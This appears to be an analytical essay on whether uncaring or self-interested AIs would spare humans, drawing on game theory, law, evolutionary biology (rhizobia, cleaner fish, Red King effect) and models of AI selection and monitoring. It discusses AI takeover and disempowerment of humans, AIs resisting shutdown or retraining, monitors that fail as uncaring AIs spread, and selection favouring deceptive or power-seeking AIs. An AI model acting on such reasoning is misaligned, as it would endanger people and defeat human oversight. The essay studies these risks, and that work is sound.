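In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) responds to the objection that justice of this kind would leave the most vulnerable people unprotected. He uses a game that Sugden based on British workers' collections for sick colleagues before the welfare state. In each period, one member of a group falls sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. Members who refuse lose their good standing, and nobody has to help them until they make a required contribution. Vanderschraaf adds members who fall sick as often as the rest but can never contribute,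 and who always count as in good standing.

Suppose the group has *N* members, of whom *n* can contribute. A contribution costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the sick member, and δ allows for the chance that the game ends. A member who refuses saves *c* today, but might fall sick before regaining good standing and would then miss *n* − 1 contributions. Adding up that risk over the periods ahead, the member does at least as well by contributing when

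*c* ≤ δ(*n* − 1)*b* / (*N* − δ)

The table applies this to ten contributors, with *c* at 1 and *b* at 3.

| Members who can never contribute | Lowest δ at which aid to everyone is stable | Average gain to each contributor per period | Their gain if they help only one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
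| 18 | None | 0 | 0.64 |

Ten self-interested members can therefore support as many as 17 others who never give anything back. None of the ten has to care about the 17, because anyone who neglects them risks losing the help of the other nine. The nine have no reason to relent, since they save money by not helping an offender.

The problem is in the last column. Helping only those who can contribute is also an equilibrium, and so is helping nobody, as we would expect from the folk theorem. None of the ten contributors can gain by abandoning the inclusive rule alone, but they could agree to exclude the rest, which would leave all ten better off.

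Sugden doubts that self-interest would produce the inclusive rule in the first place. Two farmers might agree to help each other with the harvest, but neither would make that agreement with someone who could never help in return. He thinks people who already had a rule of mutual aid might easily extend it to those who can't help, by habit or because it would be inhumane to leave them out. AIs that had learned from people might do the same, but an indifferent agent wouldn't do it for humane reasons.

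*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that self-interested agents cannot protect the weak from the objection that nothing guarantees they will. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first, since a single example of such agents protecting the weak is enough to refute it. Humans living among superintelligences would worry more about the lack of a guarantee.

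### Retiring among robots

In *Prefer law to values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that choosing what kind of robots to live with is like choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly want neighbors who respect their property. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings for a long time, even if the robots had very different values.

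*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, describes a partial shift toward Hanson's view from an earlier expectation that law would protect humans only while AIs were about as weak as humans. The post starts from the familiar point that the strong gain by robbing anyone whose resources they could put to better use. A law that AIs enforced on one another would make stealing less worthwhile, even when the owner could do nothing to stop it.

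Matthew Barnett has given two reasons why AIs might keep such a law. AIs need predictable rules to make long-term plans, and stealing from humans would weaken those rules. Each AI will also become obsolete when better ones arrive, so it has reason to oppose a precedent for robbing those who are obsolete. Barnett compares this to a government seizing everything owned by people over 80, which would make younger people wonder whether they were next.

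We can work out how much fear this argument needs. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and the AIs consider seizing it and dividing it in proportion to what each already has. An AI with wealth *W* would then have *W* / (1 − *h*). Suppose the precedent also creates a chance *p* that this AI will later lose everything in the same way. If it weighs later losses equally with present gains, it does better by leaving humans alone when

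*W* > (1 − *p*)*W* / (1 − *h*)

which simplifies to *p* > *h*. If humans own a billionth of all wealth, an AI should refuse to join in if doing so adds more than a one-in-a-billion chance of its own ruin. If humans own half, the added chance has to be above 50 percent. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest when humans own almost nothing, and weakest early on, when they would still own most of the capital that he and Hanson expect them to live on.

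### Could AIs draw the line just above humans?

The precedent of taking human property might not frighten AIs. Young people expect to turn 80, but no AI expects to become human. AIs could agree that the property of every AI is safe, including obsolete ones, and that human property is not. People have made a similar distinction between themselves and wild animals. They have taken land from animals for thousands of years, and landowners don't seem to have trusted their neighbors any less as a result.

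AIs would find it harder to rob only humans if they justified it by saying that humans were no longer useful, because older AIs could soon stop being useful too. It would also be harder if some people had become uploads or had merged with machines. But AIs that wanted to rob humans without endangering themselves would have every reason to choose a justification that could never apply to AIs.

Robbing humans might hurt AIs more directly if the two had many debts and contracts with each other. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants from families of converted Jews. Foreign lenders couldn't recover their money from imprisoned merchants, and they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. So Barnett is right that robbing a minority can damage trade for everyone else. But this damage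 didn't stop the Inquisition, which kept what it seized and used it to find more victims, while others bore most of the losses.

The Cherokee had treaties protecting their land, and in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to white settlers by lottery. In 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave, while property law among the settlers remained intact.

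Some groups with little political power keep their property. Salib and Goldstein point out that immigrants without a vote and foreign companies can own things and enforce contracts in the United States, and that few governments tax such groups into ruin. They argue that ruinous taxes would destroy what everyone else gains by dealing with these groups. But this incentive would not protect humans if AIs no longer found them worth dealing with, which might happen.

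### Who would enforce the rule?

Mohseni replies to Hanson that a law protecting humans after they lose their leverage would need an enforcer. The enforcer would be either another AI, in which case humans would depend on how much that AI cares about them, or a constraint built into each AI, which is a form of alignment. Vanderschraaf's game suggests a third possibility, in which the enforcers don't care about the weak but punish offenders because any enforcer that failed to do so would lose the others' help. This works only while the AIs need one another, because they could not punish an AI strong enough to do without the rest.

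A law that requires very little of AIs would at least be easy to enforce. In Mohseni's model of competing AIs, caring ones leave humans a share *x* of the resources, and uncaring ones leave nothing. Monitors catch an uncaring AI with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Uncaring AIs spread when σ*q* is less than *x*. If *x* is 10 percent, catching half of the uncaring AIs and taking a tenth of their resources isn't enough to stop them from spreading. If *x* is a billionth, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1 percent creates an expected loss ten times larger than needed.

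The monitors might themselves be AIs from the same population, and Mohseni assumes that uncaring ones never catch anybody. Enforcement then collapses once the uncaring share of the population passes

1 − *x* / (σ*q*₀)

where *q*₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is honest. With *x* at 10 percent and σ*q*₀ at 20 percent, the tipping point is one half. With *x* at a billionth, the law would survive until nearly every monitor was uncaring. This is probably the best use anyone can make of the claim that sparing humans takes few resources. It still assumes that some AIs want to punish those who harm humans, and the model doesn't explain why they would.

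AIs might be able to take what humans own without breaking the law. Salib and Goldstein worry that AIs with property but no vote would be insecure, because a human government could tax away almost all the value of their property. Humans would be in the same position once AIs made the laws. Hanson's retirees would then have good reason to want a say in government as well as a pension, but he doesn't explain how they could keep that say.

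### Contract rights for AIs

Salib (a legal scholar) and Goldstein focus mainly on an earlier period, when AIs are roughly as capable as humans and each side can still destroy the other. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If an AI company finds that its AI has goals of its own, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this. In the payoffs they give below, an attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side.

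| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | 5,000 for humans, 0 for the AI |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | 0 for humans, 5,000 for the AI | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. The threat of legal penalties doesn't deter the AI, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A peace treaty wouldn't hold either, because a side that broke it successfully would leave no court to punish the breach.

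Salib and Goldstein also considered giving AIs a right not to be deleted, while still letting humans make them work. In their example, humans treat an obedient AI well enough to raise its payoff from 0 to 1,500, which leaves 3,500 for humans. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if attacking a passive opponent yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000.

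"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each side gains 3 from every deal, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful attack would be.

That sum leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But if an agent is impatient enough, no number of deals is enough. An endless series of 3s is worth 3 / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one deal to the next, and this reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. With a δ of 0.999, trading forever is worth only 3,000. If the two sides make a deal every day, a yearly discount factor of about 0.8 is enough. If they make one a year, the yearly factor has to be at least 0.9994,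 and almost no one is that patient.

The victor's payoff of 5,000 also excludes what an AI would keep earning from the resources it seized. If those earnings came to more than 3 in the time a deal takes, a patient AI would do better by attacking, as it did with the less productive trading partner.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If trade is worth *V* to each side, cooperating is the better choice only when the chance that the other side will also cooperate is at least

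1,000 / (*V* − 4,000)

Each side has to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will cooperate at 5,001, but only 17 percent sure at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant rights early, while humans could still exploit the AIs, because giving up that advantage would show that humans meant to cooperate. They would not grant a right to self-improvement, unsupervised copying or extensive privacy, any of which could upset the balance of power.

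Like Smith, they argue that comparative advantage could keep even much more capable AIs trading with humans, unless the AIs were short of energy. Their argument does not cover AIs that could defeat humanity at almost no risk and had no need to trade. They write that if the first AIs humans consider giving rights to are that powerful, "We are dead either way."

To delay that point, they suggest that humans could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Losing those chips might hurt AIs badly and humans only a little. The threat would last only until the AIs had built chip factories that humans couldn't reach.

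## What does evolution show about partnerships between unequals?

Waser also appealed to evolution, and nature does have lasting partnerships between very unequal organisms. Bacteria supply soybeans with nitrogen, predatory fish let much smaller fish clean them, and mitochondria have lived inside cells for more than a billion years. Biologists know a good deal about what keeps these partnerships going and what ends them.

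### Five routes to cooperation

An organism that helps another to its own detriment should leave fewer descendants than one that doesn't, so biologists have to explain why helping survives. In 2006 Martin Nowak, one of the two researchers who had studied win-stay, lose-shift, listed five ways helping can survive. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies them to tumors, and the last column of the table applies them to an AI and humans.

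| Route | How it works | What it would take to link an AI to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Individuals help their genetic relatives | Humans pass on the AI's own hereditary information |
| Direct reciprocity | Two individuals meet repeatedly and return each other's help | Humans have help to return |
| Indirect reciprocity | Those who help gain a good reputation, and others help them | Other AIs judge an AI by how it treats humans |
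| Network reciprocity | Clusters of cooperators do better than defectors | AIs gain by having humans in their cluster |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators outcompete groups that contain defectors | Groups that include humans beat groups made up only of AIs |

Kin selection has an exact condition, which the biologist William Hamilton worked out. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives it as

*r* > *c* / *b*

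where *r* is how closely the two are related, *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the recipient gains. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so helping a sibling pays if it gains more than twice what the helper loses.

If an AI lost only a billionth as much by sparing humans as they gained, a relatedness (*r*) of two billionths would be enough for kin selection to favor sparing them. But *r* depends on whether the recipient passes on the heritable information that the helper carries. An AI may have learned nearly everything it knows from human writing, yet people don't make more copies of it by having children. They do spread it as long as they are the ones who copy and run it, but that is a service to the AI, not relatedness, and AIs could eventually do the copying.

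Three of the other routes also require humans to contribute something. *The effect of asymmetric reproductive ability on the evolution of cooperation* describes how cooperators survive by forming compact clusters that resist defectors. These clusters work because their members benefit one another, and humans who added nothing would weaken them. Indirect reciprocity is the exception, because humans could benefit from it without contributing anything. It would depend on AIs caring how other AIs treat humans, just as a law among AIs would depend on enforcers.

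### Soybeans that cut off the oxygen

Soybean roots house bacteria called rhizobia in small lumps, or nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could spend on multiplying. Several strains usually share a plant, so a strain that fixes little nitrogen can live on the food the plant supplies in return for the others' nitrogen. The plant can't reliably keep such strains out.

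In 2003, scientists in California and Edinburgh tested whether soybeans punish root bacteria that don't supply them with nitrogen. They replaced the air around normal bacteria with argon and oxygen, which cut nitrogen fixation to about 1 percent of its usual rate. They treated whole plants, half of a plant's roots and single nodules. In each case the bacteria that fixed little nitrogen did worse, and overall their reproductive success fell by about half. Within 48 hours, their nodules contained less oxygen and let less of it in.

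Even at 1 percent of the usual rate, nitrogen fixation would have let the bacteria quadruple in number during the ten days of the single-nodule experiment, so they weren't simply short of nitrogen. Still, *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* finds it less clear whether plants actively penalize poor nitrogen fixers. Nodules in natural soils probably contain a mixture of strains, and a poor fixer might escape the penalty if it shares a nodule with better ones.

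*Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* explains why plants need this kind of control. A plant takes months or years to produce a new generation, while its bacteria can divide within hours, so cheats are much more likely to arise among the bacteria. Similarly, present AIs change much faster than people do but run on chips and electricity that people can cut off. An AI with its own power stations would be harder to control this way, like a bacterium that no longer needed the plant's oxygen.

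The plant also has to need the bacteria. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, point out that other sources of nutrients, including artificial fertilizer, can strongly affect what plants and microbes exchange. A well-fertilized soybean has less use for bacteria, however productive they are.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, which biologists call its clients. A cleaner may have more than 2,000 encounters with clients a day and eat about 1,200 parasites. But cleaners prefer some clients' mucus to parasites, and they cheat by biting it off. Clients jolt when bitten, so observers can estimate how often cleaners cheat.

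About 15 percent of client species hunt fish the size of a cleaner. The rest can't gain anything by cheating a cleaner, but they can swim away or chase it. Bshary and Noë's figures suggest that chasing works almost as well as being able to eat the cleaner.

| Client | Typical jolts in 100 seconds of cleaning |
|---|---|
| Predators | 0 |
| Clients on their next visit after chasing the cleaner | 0 |
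| Clients in general | About 5 |
| Two species when they visit in large schools | About 20 |

Fish in schools may do badly because they stay with the school even when the cleaner bites them. When the same species visit alone, they jolt about as often as other clients. Clients that can choose between cleaning stations usually leave after a bite, and long-nosed parrotfish went to a different cleaner next time in about 90 percent of cases. When a client with a choice and one without arrived together, the cleaner served the one with a choice first in 65 of 66 cases.

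Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, tested whether being chased or abandoned changes how cleaner fish behave. They offered 24 cleaners plastic plates holding pieces of prawn and pieces of a less popular mixture containing fish flakes. Initially, 91 percent of the pieces the fish ate first were prawn. The plate then chased eight of the fish for a second or two whenever they ate prawn, moved away from another eight when they did, and did nothing in response to the last eight.

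After six training sessions, the fish from the first two groups ate significantly less prawn, even though the plate no longer reacted. The third group now ate all its prawn first. The experiment supports part of Waser's argument by showing that a party can get better treatment without being able to do serious harm, as long as it can make cheating unprofitable. Cleaners have good reason to avoid a chase, because in 95 percent of observations the chase ended the visit and therefore the meal.

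A client with no control does much worse. When researchers gave cleaners an anesthetized surgeonfish without parasites, most of them scraped at its surface even though they had prawns to eat. Rufus Johnstone and Redouan Bshary found the same pattern in a model that Bshary and Noë describe. In the model, both sides benefit as long as the potential victim can end the encounter. As its control weakens and the temptation to exploit it grows, the partnership turns into parasitism. Humans would have trouble leaving a partnership with a superintelligence that controlled the planet.

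The inequality is more dangerous for the cleaner when its client is a predator. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that a predator spares a cleaner because many future cleanings are worth more to it than one meal. A patient agent keeps a trading partner for the same reason, when continued trade is worth more than seizing the partner's resources. Nobody had tested Trivers's idea when Bshary and Noë wrote, and they mention some evidence that predators sometimes eat cleaners. Even if Trivers is right, the cleaner's safety depends on the predator needing it.

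### An advantage for the slower partner

*The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) found that the slower-evolving species in a mutualism is likely to get more than its share of the benefits. This suggests that although AIs could change much faster than humans, humans wouldn't necessarily be at a disadvantage. The name plays on the Red Queen effect, in which species in conflict have to evolve quickly just to keep up with each other.

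*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) models pairs of individuals from two different species, each either generous or selfish. If at least one is generous, each receives a benefit of 2. A lone generous individual gives up 1, while two generous partners give up half each.

| | The other is generous | The other is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **You are generous** | 1.5 for you | 1 for you |
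| **You are selfish** | 2 for you | 0 for you |

In this game, the best reply to generosity is selfishness and the best reply to selfishness is generosity, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma selfishness is always the best reply. If *y* is the share of the other species that is generous, an individual scores 1 + 0.5*y* on average by being generous and 2*y* by being selfish. Being selfish is better when *y* is above two thirds.

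Suppose one species evolves so fast that it adapts completely before the other changes at all. If less than two thirds of the slow species is generous, generosity takes over in the fast species, and the slow species can then become selfish and benefit from the fast species' generosity. If more than two thirds of the slow species is generous, the fast species becomes selfish instead. If all starting points are equally likely, the slow species gets the better deal two thirds of the time. Gokhale and Traulsen also find that most starting points favor the slow species when the fast species evolves eight times as fast.

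The advantage disappears when more individuals take part. In a version with 20 players, the threshold falls from two thirds to 6.3 percent, because each individual can usually count on someone else to be generous. In the extreme case, the slow species then wins from only about 6 percent of starting points. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) find in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that rewards or unequal payoffs can also switch the advantage from one side to the other.

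Biologists have suggested applying the idea to corals, which evolve more slowly than the algae inside them. According to *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses*, the coral would in effect be "enslaving" the algae by repeatedly forcing selfish types to become generous again. But each coral colony houses many algal cells, so the two-player version may be the wrong one.

The payoffs are a bigger problem for the hope that slow humans could hold out against fast AIs. Both sides get 0 when both are selfish, so each needs at least one of them to be generous. If an AI could get 1.2 when both were selfish, by doing the work itself, selfishness would be its best choice whatever humans did. Unlike an evolving species, a superintelligence could also look ahead and refuse to let humans lock it into a poor deal.

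### Mitochondria and farm animals

Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in complex cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni discusses them as a possible counterexample to his claim that partnerships between unequals are unstable. He replies that the host still needs what they do. Most of their genes have also moved to the host's nucleus, which gives the host control over them.

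*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, shows what can happen when a host no longer needs its partner. It acquired a biochemical pathway that made its mitochondrion dispensable, then lost the mitochondrion. A part that does nothing useful can disappear even if it hardly burdens the organism, because natural selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it. Similarly, an AI that built its own replacement for human work could let humans disappear without being hostile to them.

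People keep domesticated animals for different reasons, including food, work and company. But people largely control how these animals breed and who looks after them, so Mohseni expects that humans in a similar partnership with AI would survive on the AI's terms. The human population could also fall sharply if the AI stopped wanting what humans provided, as happened to horses.

Biologists usually measure the benefits of a partnership in offspring. By that measure, domestication has been very good for chickens, which outnumber people, though most of them live short lives in crowded sheds. A pet cat may live longer and more comfortably than a wild one because its owner wants its company, not its meat. Neither animal has much control over what happens to it. A partnership can therefore count as a mutualism in biology and still leave the weaker side worse off by any standard humans would apply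 to themselves.

### Do rivals usually leave each other alone?

Optimists point out that most species neither help nor destroy one another. People ignore most plankton and swim away from jellyfish. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves catch rodents and leave the baby monkeys alone. On this view, a more capable AI could more easily exterminate humans, but it could also more easily cooperate with them or avoid them, so its extra ability is no reason to expect a worse outcome.

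Avoidance is common in nature, but many of the pairs of species counted as avoiding each other want different things or hardly ever meet. Over the past few centuries, humans have become more capable of avoiding other animals, yet they have driven many species extinct. Better technology also gave humans larger populations and new uses for land. Much of the damage was incidental. For example, a farmer who clears a forest may have nothing against the beetles in it but still destroys their habitat.

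People have also wiped out animals that were no threat to them. European explorers found Steller's sea cow, a huge and harmless plant eater, in 1741. Hunters killed it for its meat, and it was extinct within about 30 years. Sea cows would have been much safer if people had had no use for them or for the place where they lived. Indifference protects a species only when the species isn't in the way, and an agent with an insatiable goal would eventually have a use for almost everything.

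A relationship that stops short of extinction is also not necessarily peaceful. People kill vast numbers of mosquitoes with little effect on the survival of mosquitoes as a group. In an equivalent relationship with humans, AIs could kill billions of people.

### Why selection might favor uncaring AIs

In the examples so far, the stronger side has been a species with fairly settled habits. AIs could instead come in many versions, some more considerate than others, and the considerate ones might not last. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs will meet the usual conditions for evolution because they will differ from one another, new versions will inherit traits from old ones, and some versions will spread more than others. Suppose a company uses two AIs, one that is easy to switch off and one that has become part of its daily operations. The company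 is more likely to switch off the first, so the second kind spreads even if nobody wanted AIs that were hard to remove.

Hendrycks also concludes that several of the routes to cooperation wouldn't protect humans for long. People seldom cooperate with ravens because the two have no strong reciprocal relationship, and a far more capable AI would have as little to gain from cooperating with people. AIs could still benefit one another, so reciprocity might develop among them and leave humans out. Groups of AIs would also do better without humans unless the humans contributed something. Chimpanzees are often helpful within their own troop and vicious toward other troops, and AIs that grew loyal to one another might treat humans the way chimpanzees treat other troops.

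Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, saying that helping spreads when *c* / *b* is greater than *r*, rather than less. If humans and AIs have no relatedness at all, the correct rule still supports the conclusion that kinship wouldn't lead AIs to help humans. Hendrycks adds that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and wouldn't want AIs to treat them the way humans treat cows.

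He doesn't rely on moral progress to change this. It would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI might conclude that it should create as much pleasure as possible, and then replace humans with digital minds that use less space and energy. He has more hope for good incentives during training, an artificial conscience, and coalitions of cooperative AIs that restrain exploitative ones. People would have to design and maintain all three.

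Developers, however, choose which AIs to train, copy and retire. Mohseni notes that this makes the process more like domestication than natural selection, and people have bred gentle animals from dangerous ones. Humans are the domesticators as long as developers make these choices. But developers can select only for what they notice. Hendrycks warns that people who reward AIs for answers that seem right may end up with AIs that tell them what they want to hear. Competing developers may also choose the AI that earns the most.

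### How fast uncaring AIs would spread

In Mohseni's model of competing AIs, uncaring ones spread when the expected sanction on them, σ*q*, is smaller than the share *x* that caring ones leave to humans. Each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps, which is 1 − *x* for caring AIs and 1 − σ*q*, on average, for uncaring ones. If *z* is the uncaring share of the population, it changes at the rate

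*z*(1 − *z*)(*x* − σ*q*)

The ratio of uncaring to caring AIs, *z* / (1 − *z*), therefore multiplies by *e*^(*x* − σ*q*) in each generation. A generation is the time in which an AI that keeps everything grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or about 1.4 doublings. As the uncaring share goes from 1 to 99 percent, the ratio rises from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so without sanctions this rise takes about 9.2 / *x* generations.

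Resources can't keep growing for nearly that long if *x* is small. If a thousand billion billion stars are within reach, going from the power humanity controls today to the output of all of them would take about 115 doublings, or 80 generations. The last column shows the share uncaring AIs would reach in that time, starting from 1 percent.

| Share left to humans (*x*) | Generations to go from 1 to 99 percent | Uncaring share after 80 generations |
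|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 92 | 97 percent |
| 1 percent | 920 | 2.2 percent |
| One part in a million | 9.2 million | 1.00008 percent |
| One part in a billion | 9.2 billion | 1.00000008 percent |

This strongly supports the argument that a superintelligence would cooperate with humans because doing so would use few resources. If sparing humans took only a billionth of an AI's resources in every generation, selection against sparing them would be far too slow to matter during the expansion. AIs could keep replacing one another afterward, but nine billion generations is still a very long time. In a population of fewer than about a billion AIs, chance would probably affect the outcome more than such a small difference.

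Sanctions can also slow the spread of uncaring AIs without stopping it. With *x* at 10 percent and an expected sanction of 9 percent, uncaring AIs take over in 920 generations instead of 92. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, the takeover speeds up because fewer honest monitors remain. In the earlier example, where the tipping point was one half, the ratio of uncaring to caring AIs grows by 2 percent a generation when 60 percent of AIs are uncaring, and by 8 percent when 90 percent are.

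However, an AI's disadvantage against a rival may be much larger than the share of resources it eventually leaves to humans. If it pauses for a month to move people to safety while the rival's industry doubles, it falls as far behind as if it had given up a billionth of its resources in each of nearly 700 million generations.

Caring might also come with other traits that affect growth. If uncaring AIs grew 1 percent faster because they were more deceptive or more eager for power, they would take over in about 920 generations, however little the others gave to humans. Considerate AIs would win just as surely if customers' preference for them made them grow 1 percent faster. Such traits would matter far more than the billionth it takes to spare humans. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect some dangerous traits to spread, but he doesn't show that they would outweigh the commercial value of being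 trustworthy.

### When caring AIs leave the giving to others

Mohseni also shows how the AIs that care most about humans could end up doing the giving. If several AIs want humans to do well, each is better off when another provides the resources. In every equilibrium of his model, an AI gives something only if all those that care more have already given everything they have. The most generous AIs therefore grow more slowly than the rest. If at least one AI cares too little to keep humans above their pre-AI standard of living on its own, the human share eventually falls to that standard or below.

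Humans' modest needs help here too, but less. Suppose humans need a billionth of all resources, and a single AI that owns 1 percent of all resources provides that amount. It gives up a ten-millionth of what it has, which is a hundred times the fraction it would give if all the AIs shared the burden. It could still do this for millions of generations before its share shrank much.

In his simulation combining selection with growing AI capability, Mohseni assumes that humans need far more, a third of all resources, to be as well off as before AI. At the start, 80 percent of the AIs care enough to monitor the others, 1 percent don't care at all, and the rest fall somewhere between. An AI that the monitors catch loses half its resources. The monitors would catch about 65 percent of offenders at first, but by the time AIs are a thousand times as capable, they would catch only 0.7 percent, even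 if the share of monitors stayed the same.

| Speed of selection | How far through the transition average human welfare falls below its pre-AI level |
|---|---|
| No selection | 75 percent |
| Slow | 68 percent |
| Medium | 49 percent |
| Fast | 29 percent |

These results depend on Mohseni's choices for how quickly capability grows and detection worsens, and they aren't forecasts. They show that selection can matter a great deal when humans need a large share and AIs become harder to monitor. If humans needed only one part in a billion, the differences in growth would be tiny, although an AI that cared too little could still refuse to provide it.

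### Could a far-sighted AI keep its values and still compete?

In all these models, an AI that cares about humans gives them resources while it is still competing. A far-sighted AI that cares about humans could instead reinvest everything while it had rivals, just as an uncaring AI would, and spend its resources on humans once the competition was over. Selection couldn't favor either AI while both behaved the same way.

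If an AI gives away 10 percent of its resources in every generation, after 80 generations it has only about a three-thousandth of what it would have had by keeping everything. If it instead keeps everything until the end and then gives humans 10 percent, they receive about 3,000 times as much. A far-sighted AI would also try to make sure that its copies and successors kept its values, so selection would have fewer differences to act on.

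Selection can act on either an AI's values or its foresight. An AI that wants power for its own sake will compete hard even if it is shortsighted. An AI with other values needs enough foresight to see that it should compete now and pursue those values later. Early AIs might be as impatient and inconsistent as people, and selection could gradually eliminate their concern for humans before any learned to plan this well. A slight concern for humans is more likely to survive if far-sighted AIs appear within a few generations.

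Waiting would also be harder on humans than on the AI. An investor who plans to give to charity at 80 can let the money grow, but that doesn't help people who need food this year. A caring AI would have to keep humans alive during the competition, and humans might most need it to slow down in the early months, when its industry was doubling fastest and a pause would set it back most. If it always expected another rival, it might never start giving.

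## Could fear of stronger agents make it wise to treat the weak well?

An AI that expects rivals may put off giving humans anything. But if it thinks it might one day meet a stronger agent, it may have a reason to treat humans well now. Waser hinted at this in 2010, saying that something bigger and smarter might object to the destruction of humanity. Greenblatt's estimate of how many people would survive a takeover also relied heavily on rewards from outside parties.

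### Cheap insurance

Write *c* for the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing humans, and *L* for the share it would lose if a stronger agent treated it badly. If *p* is the probability that its mercy prevents that loss, a self-interested AI should spare humans when

*pL* > *c*

If *c* is a billionth of what the AI has and *L* is all of it, *p* only has to exceed one in a billion. The AI could doubt that a stronger agent exists, that the two will meet, that the stronger one will learn what happened to humans, and that it will care. If each of these has only a 1 percent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, *p* is one in 100 million, ten times what is needed. A fifth condition with the same chance would lower *p* to one in ten billion, and the AI would not give up *c*.

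The condition leaves out judges who dislike mercy. A stronger agent might resent an AI for sparing a species that could build more dangerous machines. If mercy has a chance *q* of saving the AI and a chance *r* of ruining it, the condition becomes

(*q* − *r*)*L* > *c*

With *c* this small, the decision depends mostly on which of the two chances is larger.

### Stronger aliens

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so another civilization could have a head start of millions of years. An AI that took over Earth would hope that any such civilization would spare it, and that civilization might fear a still stronger one. They could all treat weaker agents as they hope stronger ones will treat them, and protect only those who have done the same. Humans would give nothing back, like the members of Vanderschraaf's group who can never contribute, but the AI would spare them to keep its good standing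 with agents it had not yet met.

It might be a very long time before the AI needs that good standing. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise some would already have taken Earth. If they set out when the AI did, and both travel at nearly the speed of light, they will meet in about 50 million years. An AI that discounts the future by a millionth a year would give a loss at that date only 2 parts in 10²² of the weight it gives the same loss today. Even if the loss were certain, insuring against it would be worth a billionth of the amount at stake only if the AI's discount rate were below about four parts in ten million a year.

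Aliens also increase what an AI gives up by sparing humans. If the AI starts expanding later, aliens take some of the space it would have had. Matolcsi puts this loss at one part in 100 million at most for each year of delay, but that upper limit is 50 times the yearly loss that Ord's figure implies from galaxies moving out of reach.

The rule may also fail because the strongest agent has nobody to fear, and so has no reason to follow it. The second strongest gains nothing by being merciful either, because it fears only the strongest, which will do as it likes. The same reasoning applies to each weaker agent in turn, down to the AI that rules Earth. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma defect from the first round for a similar reason if they know which round is the last.

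A rule of mercy toward weaker agents works only if agents are unsure of their rank. Suppose each one thinks it has a chance *u* of meeting a stronger agent that would otherwise take everything. If stronger agents follow the rule, mercy is worthwhile when *u* is above one in a billion. Even if 99 percent of them know they are at the top and ignore the rule, a *u* above one in ten million is enough. But uncertainty about rank doesn't make mercy likely, because there is also an equilibrium in which every agent is ruthless and none gains by showing mercy, since no stronger agent rewards it.

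The AI might also explore for millions of years, conclude that nothing stronger would ever reach it, and stop treating the weak well. Stopping would be harder if it had changed its own goals so that it truly valued weaker agents. It might have reason to make that change if it expected stronger agents to read its mind, since they could trust its values more than its past behavior.

An AI that feared stronger agents could scan everyone's brains, kill everyone, and produce the scans if anyone stronger asked. This would use fewer resources than treating living people well. In a discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepted that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Living people would be safer only if the aliens cared how the AI had obtained the scans.

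### Simulations that reward mercy

A stronger agent might already be watching the AI. Matolcsi imagines humans who solve the alignment problem, settle much of the universe, and use a little of their wealth to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that can take over the world but hasn't yet built much larger minds.

When an AI seizes power in a simulation, the humans outside watch what it does. To pass their test, it must stop other dangerous AIs, leave people unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is smart enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on.

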